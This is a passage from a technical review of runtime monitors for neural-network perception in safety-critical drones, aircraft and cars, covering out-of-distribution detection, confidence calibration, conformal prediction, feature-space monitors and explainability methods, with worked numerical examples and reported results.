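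Checking each property separately also misses unusual combinations. An image might be fairly dark and have many edges, and even if neither value is extreme, no dark training image may have had so many edges. To catch such cases, Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where x holds the four values, μ is their average over the training set and Σ describes how they vary together. A departure from the average adds more to the distance if it goes against the usual correlation between the values.

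Even this distance captures little of what the image shows. Shuffling all the pixels of a runway photograph would change its edge amount but not its brightness, saturation or entropy, because these depend only on how often each pixel value occurs. A runway on an artificial island could easily match the training images in all four properties.

### What the DLR flight tests found

In October 2022 the DLR team flew a six-rotor drone twelve times along the same waypoints at Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people. The team had trained the detector, a small version of the widely used YOLO, on a public set of aerial images and on pictures from its own earlier flights.

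Six flights kept to the detector's limits on altitude, speed and camera angle. The other six deliberately broke at least one, with altitudes of 10, 15 or 80 metres, speeds of 15 m/s, or a camera tilted 45 degrees forward or back. For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. The flights produced 6,993 images. The team labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects.

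The team then compared the detector's results on all labelled images with those on images inside the ODD. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of people the detector finds:

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The detector therefore worked much better within its limits, which supports monitoring them. But the size of the improvement depends on the test plan, because half the flights were meant to break the limits. Normal operation would include fewer images taken outside the limits, so filtering them out would change the average less. The comparison also does not separate the effects of altitude, speed and camera angle, so it cannot show whether 50 metres is the right ceiling.

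Inside the ODD, the detector still missed about one person in eight. It can process up to 15 images per second, so a hovering aircraft has several chances to find the same person. But successive images are very similar, so a person who is hard to detect in one will often be hard to detect in the next.

The flight with the taped lens shows why the drone also needed an image monitor. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so its flight data met the ODD limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy looked much the same as on the other flights, because blur mixes neighbouring pixels without changing their average much. But the edge amount was at most 0.01 with the tape on and at least 0.1 in the comparison images, so any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups.

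This is clear evidence, but only for one severe fault, and milder blur might fall between the two values. The tests also did not cover a complete safety system. The monitors marked results as trustworthy or not on the operator's video, but the team had not connected them to the autopilot or used the separate hardware for detector and monitor that certification would require.

### Autoencoders and unfamiliar content

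A monitor needs some model of what training images contain to detect an island where there should be fields. One option is an autoencoder, a neural network in which an encoder f compresses the image x into a short code and a decoder g rebuilds the image from that code. Developers train the network on familiar images and use the reconstruction error as the alarm score, z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt images.

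The method assumes that a network trained only on normal data will rebuild normal images more accurately than abnormal ones. An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild farmland might turn the sea around an island runway into something like fields, and the large error would raise an alarm. But *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for OOD detection in reinforcement learning, warns that powerful autoencoders sometimes rebuild unfamiliar inputs well too. A low error therefore does not establish that an image is familiar.

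For example, suppose every training point lies on the line y = 2x, with x between 0 and 1. An autoencoder can compress each point to a single number, its position along the line, and recover the point perfectly. It can do the same for (100, 200), which is nowhere near the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that neural autoencoders can also have zero reconstruction error far from all training data.

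The same weakness appears with real images. In experiments with handwritten digits, *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) reports that some unfamiliar digits had a lower reconstruction error than at least 48 percent of the familiar test images. A threshold low enough to catch them would also reject about half of the familiar images.

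A longer code makes the problem worse, because a network whose code has as many numbers as the image can learn to copy any input. The 2018 paper addresses this by also measuring the code's Mahalanobis distance from the codes of the training images. In the example above, the point (100, 200) has a perfect reconstruction but a code about a hundred times larger than any in training, so the second check would catch it.

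### Density models that prefer foreign images

A density model directly estimates how familiar each image x is by assigning it a density p(x), which should be high where training images are common. The monitor raises an alarm if p(x) is too low. A normalizing flow, a common type of density model, uses a reversible function to turn the image into a point z that follows a simple bell-shaped distribution. It then computes the density from log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|, where the last term accounts for how much the function stretches or squeezes space around x.

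Deep generative models can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower value means a likelier image, the CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the flow assigned the house numbers a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher.

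The same happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of density model. But a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

Detection based on such scores can be far worse than guessing. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random foreign image as more foreign than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50 percent. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) report an AUROC below 10 percent for CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

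A biased coin helps to explain this. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But almost every real sequence has about 600 heads, because far more sequences have that many. A monitor that rejected only improbable sequences would accept 1,000 heads in a row. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, make the corresponding point that a region of images can have high density and still contain almost no probability. This is why the models never generate the foreign images to which they assign such high density.

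The effect depends on entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable the images are. Let P be the distribution of familiar images, Q that of foreign images and p the model. The average difference in their scores is

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P),

where KL measures how far the model is from each distribution and H is entropy. A monitor needs the left side to be positive. If the foreign images are much simpler than the familiar ones, H(Q) − H(P) is strongly negative and can outweigh the other terms, even if the model fits the familiar images perfectly. For a landing camera this is a worrying weakness, since dense fog or a covered lens produces very simple images.

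A better density model does not guarantee better detection either. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data follow one centred on 2. The correct density model, also centred on 0, gives an AUROC of about 86 percent. A wrong model, centred far to the left, gives about 92 percent because it treats larger numbers as more foreign. If the foreign data were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would drop to about 8 percent. The best way to score inputs therefore depends on where the foreign data lie, which cannot be determined from the familiar data alone.

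Researchers have proposed many fixes. Some compare two density models, and others test whether an image's density is typical rather than high. Kamkari and colleagues combine the density with an estimate of how many independent ways the data can vary near the image. As of August 2026, *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes the paradox as a reason to develop new methods.

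Kim and Yoon add random noise to each image before scoring it, with more noise for images that differ from stored training images. Noise makes simple images less predictable, so foreign images lose their scoring advantage, and the expected order returned on ten pairs of datasets. But the method worked about as well when they discarded the image and scored only the noise. In that version, the flow's score depends on how much noise was added, so the foreign images are identified by the similarity comparison that sets the amount, which uses a separate pretrained network.

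### When OOD detection can be learned

These failures raise the question of whether any method could learn to recognise foreign inputs from familiar examples alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines the task as learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest possible error as its training set grows, for every foreign distribution in a given class.

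If that class is unrestricted, the answer is no. The difficulty arises when familiar and foreign inputs overlap, for example when some foggy images could belong to either group. The detector should accept these images if foreign inputs are rare and reject them if foreign inputs are common. But the training data contain no foreign inputs, so the detector can't learn from them how common foreign inputs will be.

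Removing the overlap does not solve the problem in general. Fang and colleagues prove that learning can still fail, even for kinds of detector so simple that learning is guaranteed to succeed in ordinary classification. They also find cases where it can succeed, including images that differ clearly from the training set in both subject and style. They conclude that no one should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove similar limits for AUROC.

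Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask which assumptions make the task possible. They distinguish uniform learning, where a fixed number of examples is enough for every case in the class, from non-uniform learning, where the algorithm eventually succeeds but no such number exists in advance. A safety case would need the uniform kind, since the team has to justify the size of its dataset. Their main results are:

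| Assumption about familiar and foreign inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not always possible | Not always possible |
| More than a distance τ separates them | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one group varies smoothly | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a bounded size |

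The first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The second row leads to a simple monitor that accepts an input if it lies within τ of some training example and rejects it otherwise. If the assumption holds, this monitor never accepts a foreign input, because no foreign input can lie within τ of a familiar one. It does reject familiar inputs in gaps between the training examples, but these false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the region.

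Camera images easily meet the bounded size requirement because pixel values have a fixed range. Getting enough examples is much harder. Six landing parameters with five bins each already gave 15,625 combinations, and an image has many thousands of dimensions.

The separation is also doubtful if the monitor compares pixels. A distant vehicle on the runway may change only a few dozen pixels, while a passing cloud slightly changes nearly all of them. The dangerous image can then be closer to the training set than the harmless one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that separation is more plausible among the features of a suitably trained neural network. These features can come from a separate network, as in Kim and Yoon's method, or from the monitored model itself, in which case the result is an OMS monitor.

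*GradPCA* (2025) proves that every OOD detector, whatever features it uses, does no better than random guessing on some foreign distribution. A team that claims its monitor "detects OOD inputs" therefore needs to say which kinds of input it means. For the runway detector, these might include a dirty lens, fog, an island airport and a vehicle on the runway. The team should test each kind separately, and include some kinds that it did not use when choosing the monitor.

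## Monitoring the model's outputs and internal states

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor observes what the model has computed, so it can use evidence unavailable to input checks, such as how much higher the model scored its answer than the alternatives or whether the answer fits the previous frame. Dario and colleagues sort these monitors into four families: confidence scores, uncertainty estimates, internal features and consistency checks.

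### Strange inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues, who proposed judging monitors by the model's errors, measured how much protection a perfect OOD monitor would give. They used the known labels to simulate a monitor that rejected every foreign or altered image and accepted every ordinary one. They tested it on 27 collections of such images with two classifiers each, for 54 test cases in total.

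In 18 of these cases, the foreign images showed objects from classes the model had never learned. In the median case, the flawless monitor caught less than 93 percent of errors, and every error it missed was on an ordinary image. On blurred, brightened or maliciously altered images, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The team then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed when they scored the monitors on catching wrong answers instead of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. A monitor based on boxes in feature space caught the largest share of errors, which the usual OOD comparison did not reveal. A developer who chooses a monitor by its OOD ranking may therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

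### Confidence scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive values that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the model's softmax probabilities, and the monitor raises an alarm when it drops below a threshold. Entropy and energy are two alternative scores. Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, is high when the probabilities p_k are spread over several classes. Energy, −log Σ exp(z_k), is high when all the logits z_k are low.

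Suppose one image gives the logits (5, 2, 1) and another gives (2, −1, −2). The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.94 for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy is −5.1 for the first and −2.1 for the second, so an energy monitor could flag only the second image. This is useful only if the model makes more errors when its logits are low.

These scores take very little computation, but they can miss unusual internal features. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) traces this problem to the last layer, which reduces hundreds of features to a few logits and discards the rest of the information. If that layer used only the sum of two features, the pairs (2, 2) and (40, −36) would produce the same confidence, even if no training image had produced a pair like the second.

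An object detector attaches a confidence score to each box it reports. A monitor can check that score when a box is false, but it has no score to check when the detector misses the runway altogether, because the detector reports no box.

### Why a confidence of 0.9 need not mean 90 percent correct

A model is calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence c, a share c is correct. Softmax does not ensure this because, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, it only normalises the logits. Doubling the logits (5, 2, 1) leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises its confidence from 0.94 to 0.997. Training encourages larger logits because the usual training loss keeps falling as confidence in the right label rises, even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

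Developers measure miscalibration by sorting test predictions into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is Σ_b (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a constant T that developers choose using held-out data. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence.

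Calibration changes what a confidence score means, but it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) states that temperature scaling leaves the ranking by maximum softmax probability (MSP) unchanged. That is true for two classes, but the order can change with more. For example, two images with logits (3, 2, −10) and (3, 1, 1) have MSPs of 0.73 and 0.79. At temperature T = 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58, so the first image now has the higher MSP.

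A detector can also be well calibrated on average but dangerously overconfident in one operating condition. Suppose it reports a confidence of 0.9 on 1,000 images, and is right on 95 percent of the 900 daytime images and 45 percent of the 100 dusk images. It is right on 900 images in total, so its overall calibration error is zero, but at dusk it is wrong more often than right. Heyn and colleagues advise relating confidence scores to measured performance, and this example shows why that needs to be done separately for each important operating condition.

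### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A monitor can estimate uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same image. An ensemble produces these predictions with separately trained models. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one model. It also applies dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some neurons, during operation, so each run gives a slightly different prediction.

The monitor computes the average p̄ = (1/M) Σ p_m and the variance v = (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)², where M is the number of runs and p_m is the confidence in a given answer on run m. Four runs on one image might give 0.91, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.90, with a standard deviation (√v) of 0.02. On another image they might give 0.95, 0.40, 0.99 and 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A single run on the second image could have returned 0.95 or 0.99 and raised no alarm.

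For a runway detector, the monitor can instead compare the boxes from different runs using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the boxes barely overlap, the location is unreliable.

Ten runs take about ten times as much computing as one. Ferreira and colleagues judge that provably accurate uncertainty estimates are out of reach for real-time use, and that approximations either still require too much computing or are too unreliable for safety-critical systems. Low variance can also be misleading, because ensemble members that all learned from the same 22 runways may make the same mistake on an unfamiliar one.

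### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers, or a box into a larger box, and guarantees how often the result contains the truth. The common "split" version needs n labelled calibration examples that played no part in training:

1. Choose an error score s(x, y) that is larger the worse answer y fits the model's output on input x.
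2. Compute the score for each calibration example, using its true answer.
3. Let q be the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the tolerated miss rate.
4. For a new input x, return the set C(x) of all answers y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

If the calibration examples and the new example (X, Y) are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, then P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. This is because the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it is among the k lowest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets.

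For runway detection, the score could be the largest number of pixels by which the true box extends beyond the predicted box on any side. A missed runway gets an infinite score. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, k = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 12, the system adds 12 pixels to every side, and the enlarged box contains the whole runway with a probability of at least 90 percent.

A fixed margin does not identify bad images. To flag them, developers can divide each error by an uncertainty estimate u(x) before ranking the errors. The margin for each image then becomes q·u(x), and the monitor rejects any image whose margin is too large for the next stage to use.

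The guaranteed probability is an average over calibration sets and new inputs, so all the misses could be in images taken at dusk. The guarantee also does not apply to the accepted answers alone. For example, if there are 100 misses in 1,000 images and a monitor rejects 400 images because their sets contain several answers, all 100 misses could be among the remaining 600, giving them an error rate of 17 percent.

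Very low miss rates require very large calibration sets. If k exceeds n, no finite q exists and the prediction set must include every answer. For a miss rate of α = 0.001, the team needs at least 999 calibration examples, and for a miss rate of one in a billion, it needs about a billion.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet in service. Video frames of one landing are so similar that 2,000 frames from 20 approaches cannot replace data from 2,000 approaches. When conditions shift, the coverage guarantee no longer holds. If haze makes 30 percent of the boxes miss by more than 12 pixels, coverage is 70 percent, but the calculation does not show the drop. An OOD monitor may detect the haze, which is one reason to run it first.

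### Distances and boxes in feature space

Feature-based monitors examine the numbers, or features, that a hidden layer produces, including those that the last layer discards. They store a description of the training data's features and flag new features that do not fit it. Some measure the fit with the Mahalanobis distance, introduced earlier for image properties, using an average for each class. Others use the distance to the k-th nearest stored example.

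Box abstraction is simpler. Developers run the model on its training images, keep the features of the correct detections, and group similar ones into clusters. The lowest and highest values of each feature in a cluster define a box. At runtime, the monitor accepts a detection only if all its features lie within one box.

Suppose a detector has two features, and six correct detections form two clusters:

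| Cluster | Features of the correct detections | Resulting box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 4.0), (1.4, 4.6), (1.2, 5.0) | First feature 1.0 to 1.4, second 4.0 to 5.0 |
| 2 | (4.0, 1.0), (4.6, 1.5), (5.0, 1.2) | First feature 4.0 to 5.0, second 1.0 to 1.5 |

Three new detections then arrive:

| New detection | Distance to nearest stored detection | Two boxes | One box around all six |
|---|---|---|---|
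| (1.3, 4.8) | 0.22 | Accept | Accept |
| (2.8, 3.2) | 1.97 | Reject | Accept |
| (1.5, 4.5) | 0.14 | Reject | Accept |

The second detection is unlike anything stored, and the monitor catches it only because it uses clustering. A single box would span the empty space between the groups and include it. The third is probably a false alarm, since it lies only 0.1 outside the first box and is closer to a stored detection than the one the monitor accepts. A distance monitor with a limit of 0.5 would flag the second and accept the third, but it has to keep every stored detection and search through them.

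Incorrect training detections can make the boxes too large. If the developers had also included an incorrect detection at (2.9, 3.1), the first box would have stretched to include (2.8, 3.2). When Guérin and colleagues left out misclassified training images in their 54 cases, the average share of errors caught rose from 75 to 77 percent, while the share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68 percent. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images, so a few outliers are enough to affect the results.

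It is harder to choose which layer to monitor, and Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on this. Early layers hold details of the image, while later layers hold the model's interpretation of it. Dario and colleagues' box monitor caught few of the errors caused by corrupted images, while the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor caught most of them.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" more narrowly, for inputs where the network's internal features lack the content on which its answer should depend. A monitor that detects such inputs requires an explanation of what the features represent.

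### Consistency checks

Consistency checks compare an output with what is physically plausible or with other outputs. For example, a runway of width W at distance d should appear about f·W/d pixels wide at its near end, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 2,000, a 45-metre-wide runway at 1,500 metres should be 60 pixels wide. If the model's bounding box is 140 pixels wide, either the box or the distance is wrong.

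Other checks compare the model's outputs across successive images. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second with a camera taking 15 images per second moves less than 5 metres between images. At 1,500 metres from the runway, the runway's apparent size should change by only about 0.3 percent from one image to the next. The monitor can correct for changes in the aircraft's attitude and raise an alarm if the IoU of successive boxes is below a limit. It can also raise an alarm if the model fails to detect the runway in several of the last ten images. Ferreira and colleagues describe a similar monitor for road scenes that flags objects that keep appearing and disappearing.

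These rules are easy to explain to an assessor and need only the model's output, but they do not transfer from one task to another. They also miss errors that persist from image to image. A runway detector that places its box on the same taxiway in every image will pass the time check, and will also pass the size check if the taxiway is about as wide as the runway. A second sensor can help catch such errors, and the survey describes systems that compare a camera model's output with laser measurements or with a second camera.

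### Which score to trust

Heyn's interviewees wanted to know which measure of confidence they should use. Benchmarks give no universal answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods for recognising foreign images and found no consistent winner. The table shows AUROC in percent for five of them on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand:

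| Method | CIFAR-10, similar foreign images | ImageNet, similar foreign images | ImageNet, very different foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH (prunes and rescales features) | 75.3 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Detection also depends on how the model was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) used the same benchmark software to test 21 detection methods on 56 versions of one network, all trained on ImageNet in different ways. Average detection performance improved with the network's accuracy up to about 76 percent, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. A team that retrains its model to improve accuracy should therefore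 test the monitor again, because it may have become less effective.

Those tests concern strange images. For detecting wrong answers, the model's plain softmax confidence, or maximum softmax probability (MSP), is hard to beat. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison in which MSP was the best score across a wide range of datasets and networks. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier to 92.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and measured how well several scores separated its errors from its correct answers. MSP and entropy both reached an AUROC of 0.923, and the distance to the class average in feature space reached 0.822. Adding that distance to the other two lowered the AUROC to 0.881. An entropy monitor that rejected 15 percent of the test images reduced the error rate from 7.1 percent on all images to 2.1 percent on the rest.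 This was a single training run on clean images, so it does not show how the scores would behave in fog.

Ferreira and colleagues report that output scores detect real errors less well than foreign or altered images. This is compatible with these results, because a score can be less accurate on the harder task and still outperform other methods. According to Shin and Kim, feature monitors often add little because much of what they measure is how well the classes separate, which MSP already reflects. They expect extra features to help more where MSP performs poorly.

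Internal access may be unnecessary even for complex outputs. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained monitors for two driving models, one that maps lanes and one that plans the car's path:

| Model and failure | AUROC from internal features | AUROC without internal features |
|---|---|---|
| Lane mapping, average error above 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 |
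| Path planning, average error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 |

For lane mapping, the better monitor used only properties of the predicted lanes, such as length, curvature and duplication. For planning, the better one used the planned path, the driving command and the car's own motion. Adding internal features to either monitor produced no clear improvement. With one frame in five rejected, the lane-mapping failure rate among the remaining frames went from 32.86 to 32.78 percent.

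The reasonable default is to monitor the model's own confidence, checked against measured accuracy in each operating condition. A more elaborate monitor is worth adding if it catches errors on the team's own data that this default misses.

### Predicting when a detector misses a person

The default is of little use for detecting missed objects. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor that uses the image and the detector's features to predict whether the detector has missed a person.

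The monitor works with an unmodified YOLOv8 detector. A second network, DINO, also processes the image. It learned general visual features from unlabelled pictures, so it can supply context that a detector trained for one task may lack. The monitor combines YOLO's features at three scales, adds information from DINO's features, and converts each network's features into a vector of 64 numbers, giving vectors a and b. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). A low score means that the two networks' features do not match well, and the monitor rejects the image.

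The team labelled a training image unsafe if YOLO had missed at least one person, meaning that no predicted box overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5. It used about 64,000 photographs containing people for training and validation and 2,693 for testing. It then set the alarm threshold for a false alarm rate of 5 percent on the validation images and kept that threshold for six collections of unusual images, such as sketches, paintings and bad weather. The table gives the share of people YOLO found in the images that each monitor accepted:

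| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of six unusual collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbours on YOLO's features | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Classifier on DINO's features alone | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

The improvement is large on ordinary photographs, though YOLO still missed about one person in six in the images the monitor accepted. The improvement is small on novel images, and the nearest-neighbour monitor did better on sketches. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for both ordinary and novel images, but its results table contradicts the figure for novel images.

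Much of the advantage seems to come from training on examples of failure, which the nearest-neighbour monitor lacked. When the team replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier on both networks' features, the result was still 83.7 percent. The comparison also left out a monitor trained only on YOLO's outputs, which Advani and colleagues' results suggest could be a strong competitor.

Rejecting crowded scenes improves the score on this measure, because a picture of twenty people is more likely to contain a miss than a picture of one, and discarding it raises the share of people found in the rest. A car that rejected every crowded street would score well but be of little use on those streets. Running DINO alongside YOLO also adds substantial computation. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay, but they suggest running the check only on every N-th frame.

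### Vision-language models as monitors

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so they can bring broader knowledge to a monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues tried two, CLIP and SigLIP, in place of DINO. In this comparison, 84.5 percent of people in ordinary photographs were found with CLIP, 84.8 percent with SigLIP and 85.1 percent with DINO. Training on language made almost no difference to this task, and CLIP is about five times as large as DINO.

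Other monitors use a language model as a judge. Some driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses a judge model to score whether the path matches the reasoning. The judge worked best when it also received the path's position relative to the lanes, and its reliability varied with the type of driving decision. Such a check finds contradictions between the reasoning and the path, but it does not detect errors that both share, such as overlooking a cyclist.

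These judges can be too slow. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, warns that a collision can happen before the diagnosis is finished. It describes a lighter monitor that learns normal movements from successful demonstrations and signals a deviation within 100 milliseconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time, but it would cover 40 metres if a judge took two seconds.

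Small monitors attached to the model's internal features are far quicker. The one in *Progress Probes P²* (2026) takes 0.026 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. Monitors of this kind were the best at telling successful runs from failures in tests on 600 recorded robot runs, but not in Advani and colleagues' driving tests. A slow judge is better suited to reviewing a plan before a robot starts, or to sorting recorded drives afterwards, than to stopping a moving vehicle.

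### Choosing by access and computing budget

A supplier may deliver a model as a sealed program that returns only boxes, or may hand over the network itself. The choice of monitor depends first on this access and then on the time available for each image:

| Access to the model | Small computing budget | Larger computing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Size, position and time checks; a small classifier trained on the outputs | Repeated runs on slightly altered images; comparison with a second, independent model |
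| Confidence scores or logits | MSP, entropy or energy | The same scores averaged over repeated runs |
| Internal features | Box abstraction; a small trained probe | Nearest-neighbour distance; a second network, as in Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction |
| Freedom to modify or retrain | A model trained to reject inputs as well as classify them | Monte Carlo dropout; an ensemble |

The methods in each row also work for the rows below it. Conformal prediction works for every row because it needs only outputs and a labelled calibration set, and it adds almost no computation at runtime.

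Memory can matter as much as time on embedded hardware. With 6,410 stored detections of 512 features each, a nearest-neighbour monitor holds about 3.3 million numbers, while ten boxes over the same features need 10,240. Trained failure predictors also need enough labelled examples of the model's mistakes. A good model makes few mistakes on its training images, so the team has to collect them from held-out data and keep separate images for testing the monitor.

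## Working with a model whose decisions cannot be explained

The monitors described so far check for conditions, inputs or scores that tend to accompany errors. None of them is based on an explanation of how the model fails, because nobody has one for a large neural network.

### The missing failure model

Engineers usually design conventional alarms from a failure model, which describes how each part can fail. For example, a pedal sensor may report the pedal's position as a voltage between 0.5 and 4.5 volts. A broken wire drops the signal to 0 volts, and a short circuit to the supply raises it to 5, so the alarm treats anything below 0.5 or above 4.5 volts as a fault. This condition also holds at night, in rain and on untested roads, because a broken wire behaves the same way everywhere.

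To do the same for a neural network, engineers would have to divide it into parts, work out how each part can fail and trace the effects to the output. Four of Heyn's interviewees said they could not begin, because they saw the model only as a black box. One explained that when the system behaves wrongly, the team cannot tell a classification error from a planning or execution error. Another described the problem this creates for choosing an alarm: "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?"

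When a model's decisions cannot be explained, a team can still choose a confidence limit by counting errors on test images. It might, for example, reject any runway detection with a confidence below 0.6. But no known mechanism connects 0.6 to a particular failure in the way that a broken wire causes a reading of 0 volts, so the team has little reason to expect the limit to hold in conditions it did not test.

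### Complexity and secrecy

One interviewee gave two reasons why the company's model was a black box. The first was that nobody can say why a neural network does what it does. The second was that the supplier did not want to reveal the model's details: "That's not our choice." *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the same distinction between a function too complicated for anyone to understand and one that its owner keeps secret.

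A neural network can be too complex to understand even with full access to it. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) observe in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, that a network's architecture and weights completely explain every output, if someone works through the calculation. But when there are millions of weights, no human can make sense of that explanation.

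Secrecy can hide the fact that a simpler model would work about as well. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, but she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well. She sees no obvious way for a company to make money from three published rules.

Secrecy also makes a complex model harder to investigate. The buyer of a runway detector whose internals are secret can cover parts of an image and see whether the predicted bounding box moves, but cannot inspect the model's features or calculate how they affect its output. A contract can give the buyer that access, but it does not make the model any less complex.

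### Who needs an explanation

Cima and colleagues list operators, accident investigators and regulators as the main recipients of explanations for individual outputs, and they also see uses during development. These groups need different things:

| Audience | Question about the runway detector | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and the assessors who check their work | Does it rely on something that will be absent at other airports? | Weeks |
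| Investigators after an incident | Why did it choose the taxiway on this approach, and could that happen again? | Months |
| Pilots | Should the aircraft use this position now? | Seconds |

Developers can treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test. For example, Daedalean's aircraft detector once reported a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. A developer who suspects that this resemblance caused the error can test the idea by showing the detector more cones.

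Investigators can rerun the model only if the system stored the original images and the exact software version. A pilot has much less use than an investigator for an explanation of the network's reasoning. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft travels 350 metres closer to ground the network may be misjudging while the pilot studies a heat map for five seconds. A message such as "image too dark" would be more useful, and an input monitor can provide it without explaining the detector.

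### How explanation methods work

A saliency map shades each part of an image by its influence on the model's answer. The simplest way to make one is to slide a plain rectangle over the image and record how much the model's confidence falls at each position, which requires only the model's outputs.

Other saliency methods need access to the network. They calculate the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the score for an answer and x holds the pixel values. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. It can be close to zero even for an important pixel if the score has levelled off. Integrated Gradients therefore adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image x̄ to the real one: (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which produces a coarser map of regions.

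Local approximation imitates the model near a single image with something simpler. The best-known version, LIME, works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of connected pixels.
2. Grey out different sets of patches and record the model's confidence each time.
3. Give more weight to the altered images that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the confidence from no more than K patches.

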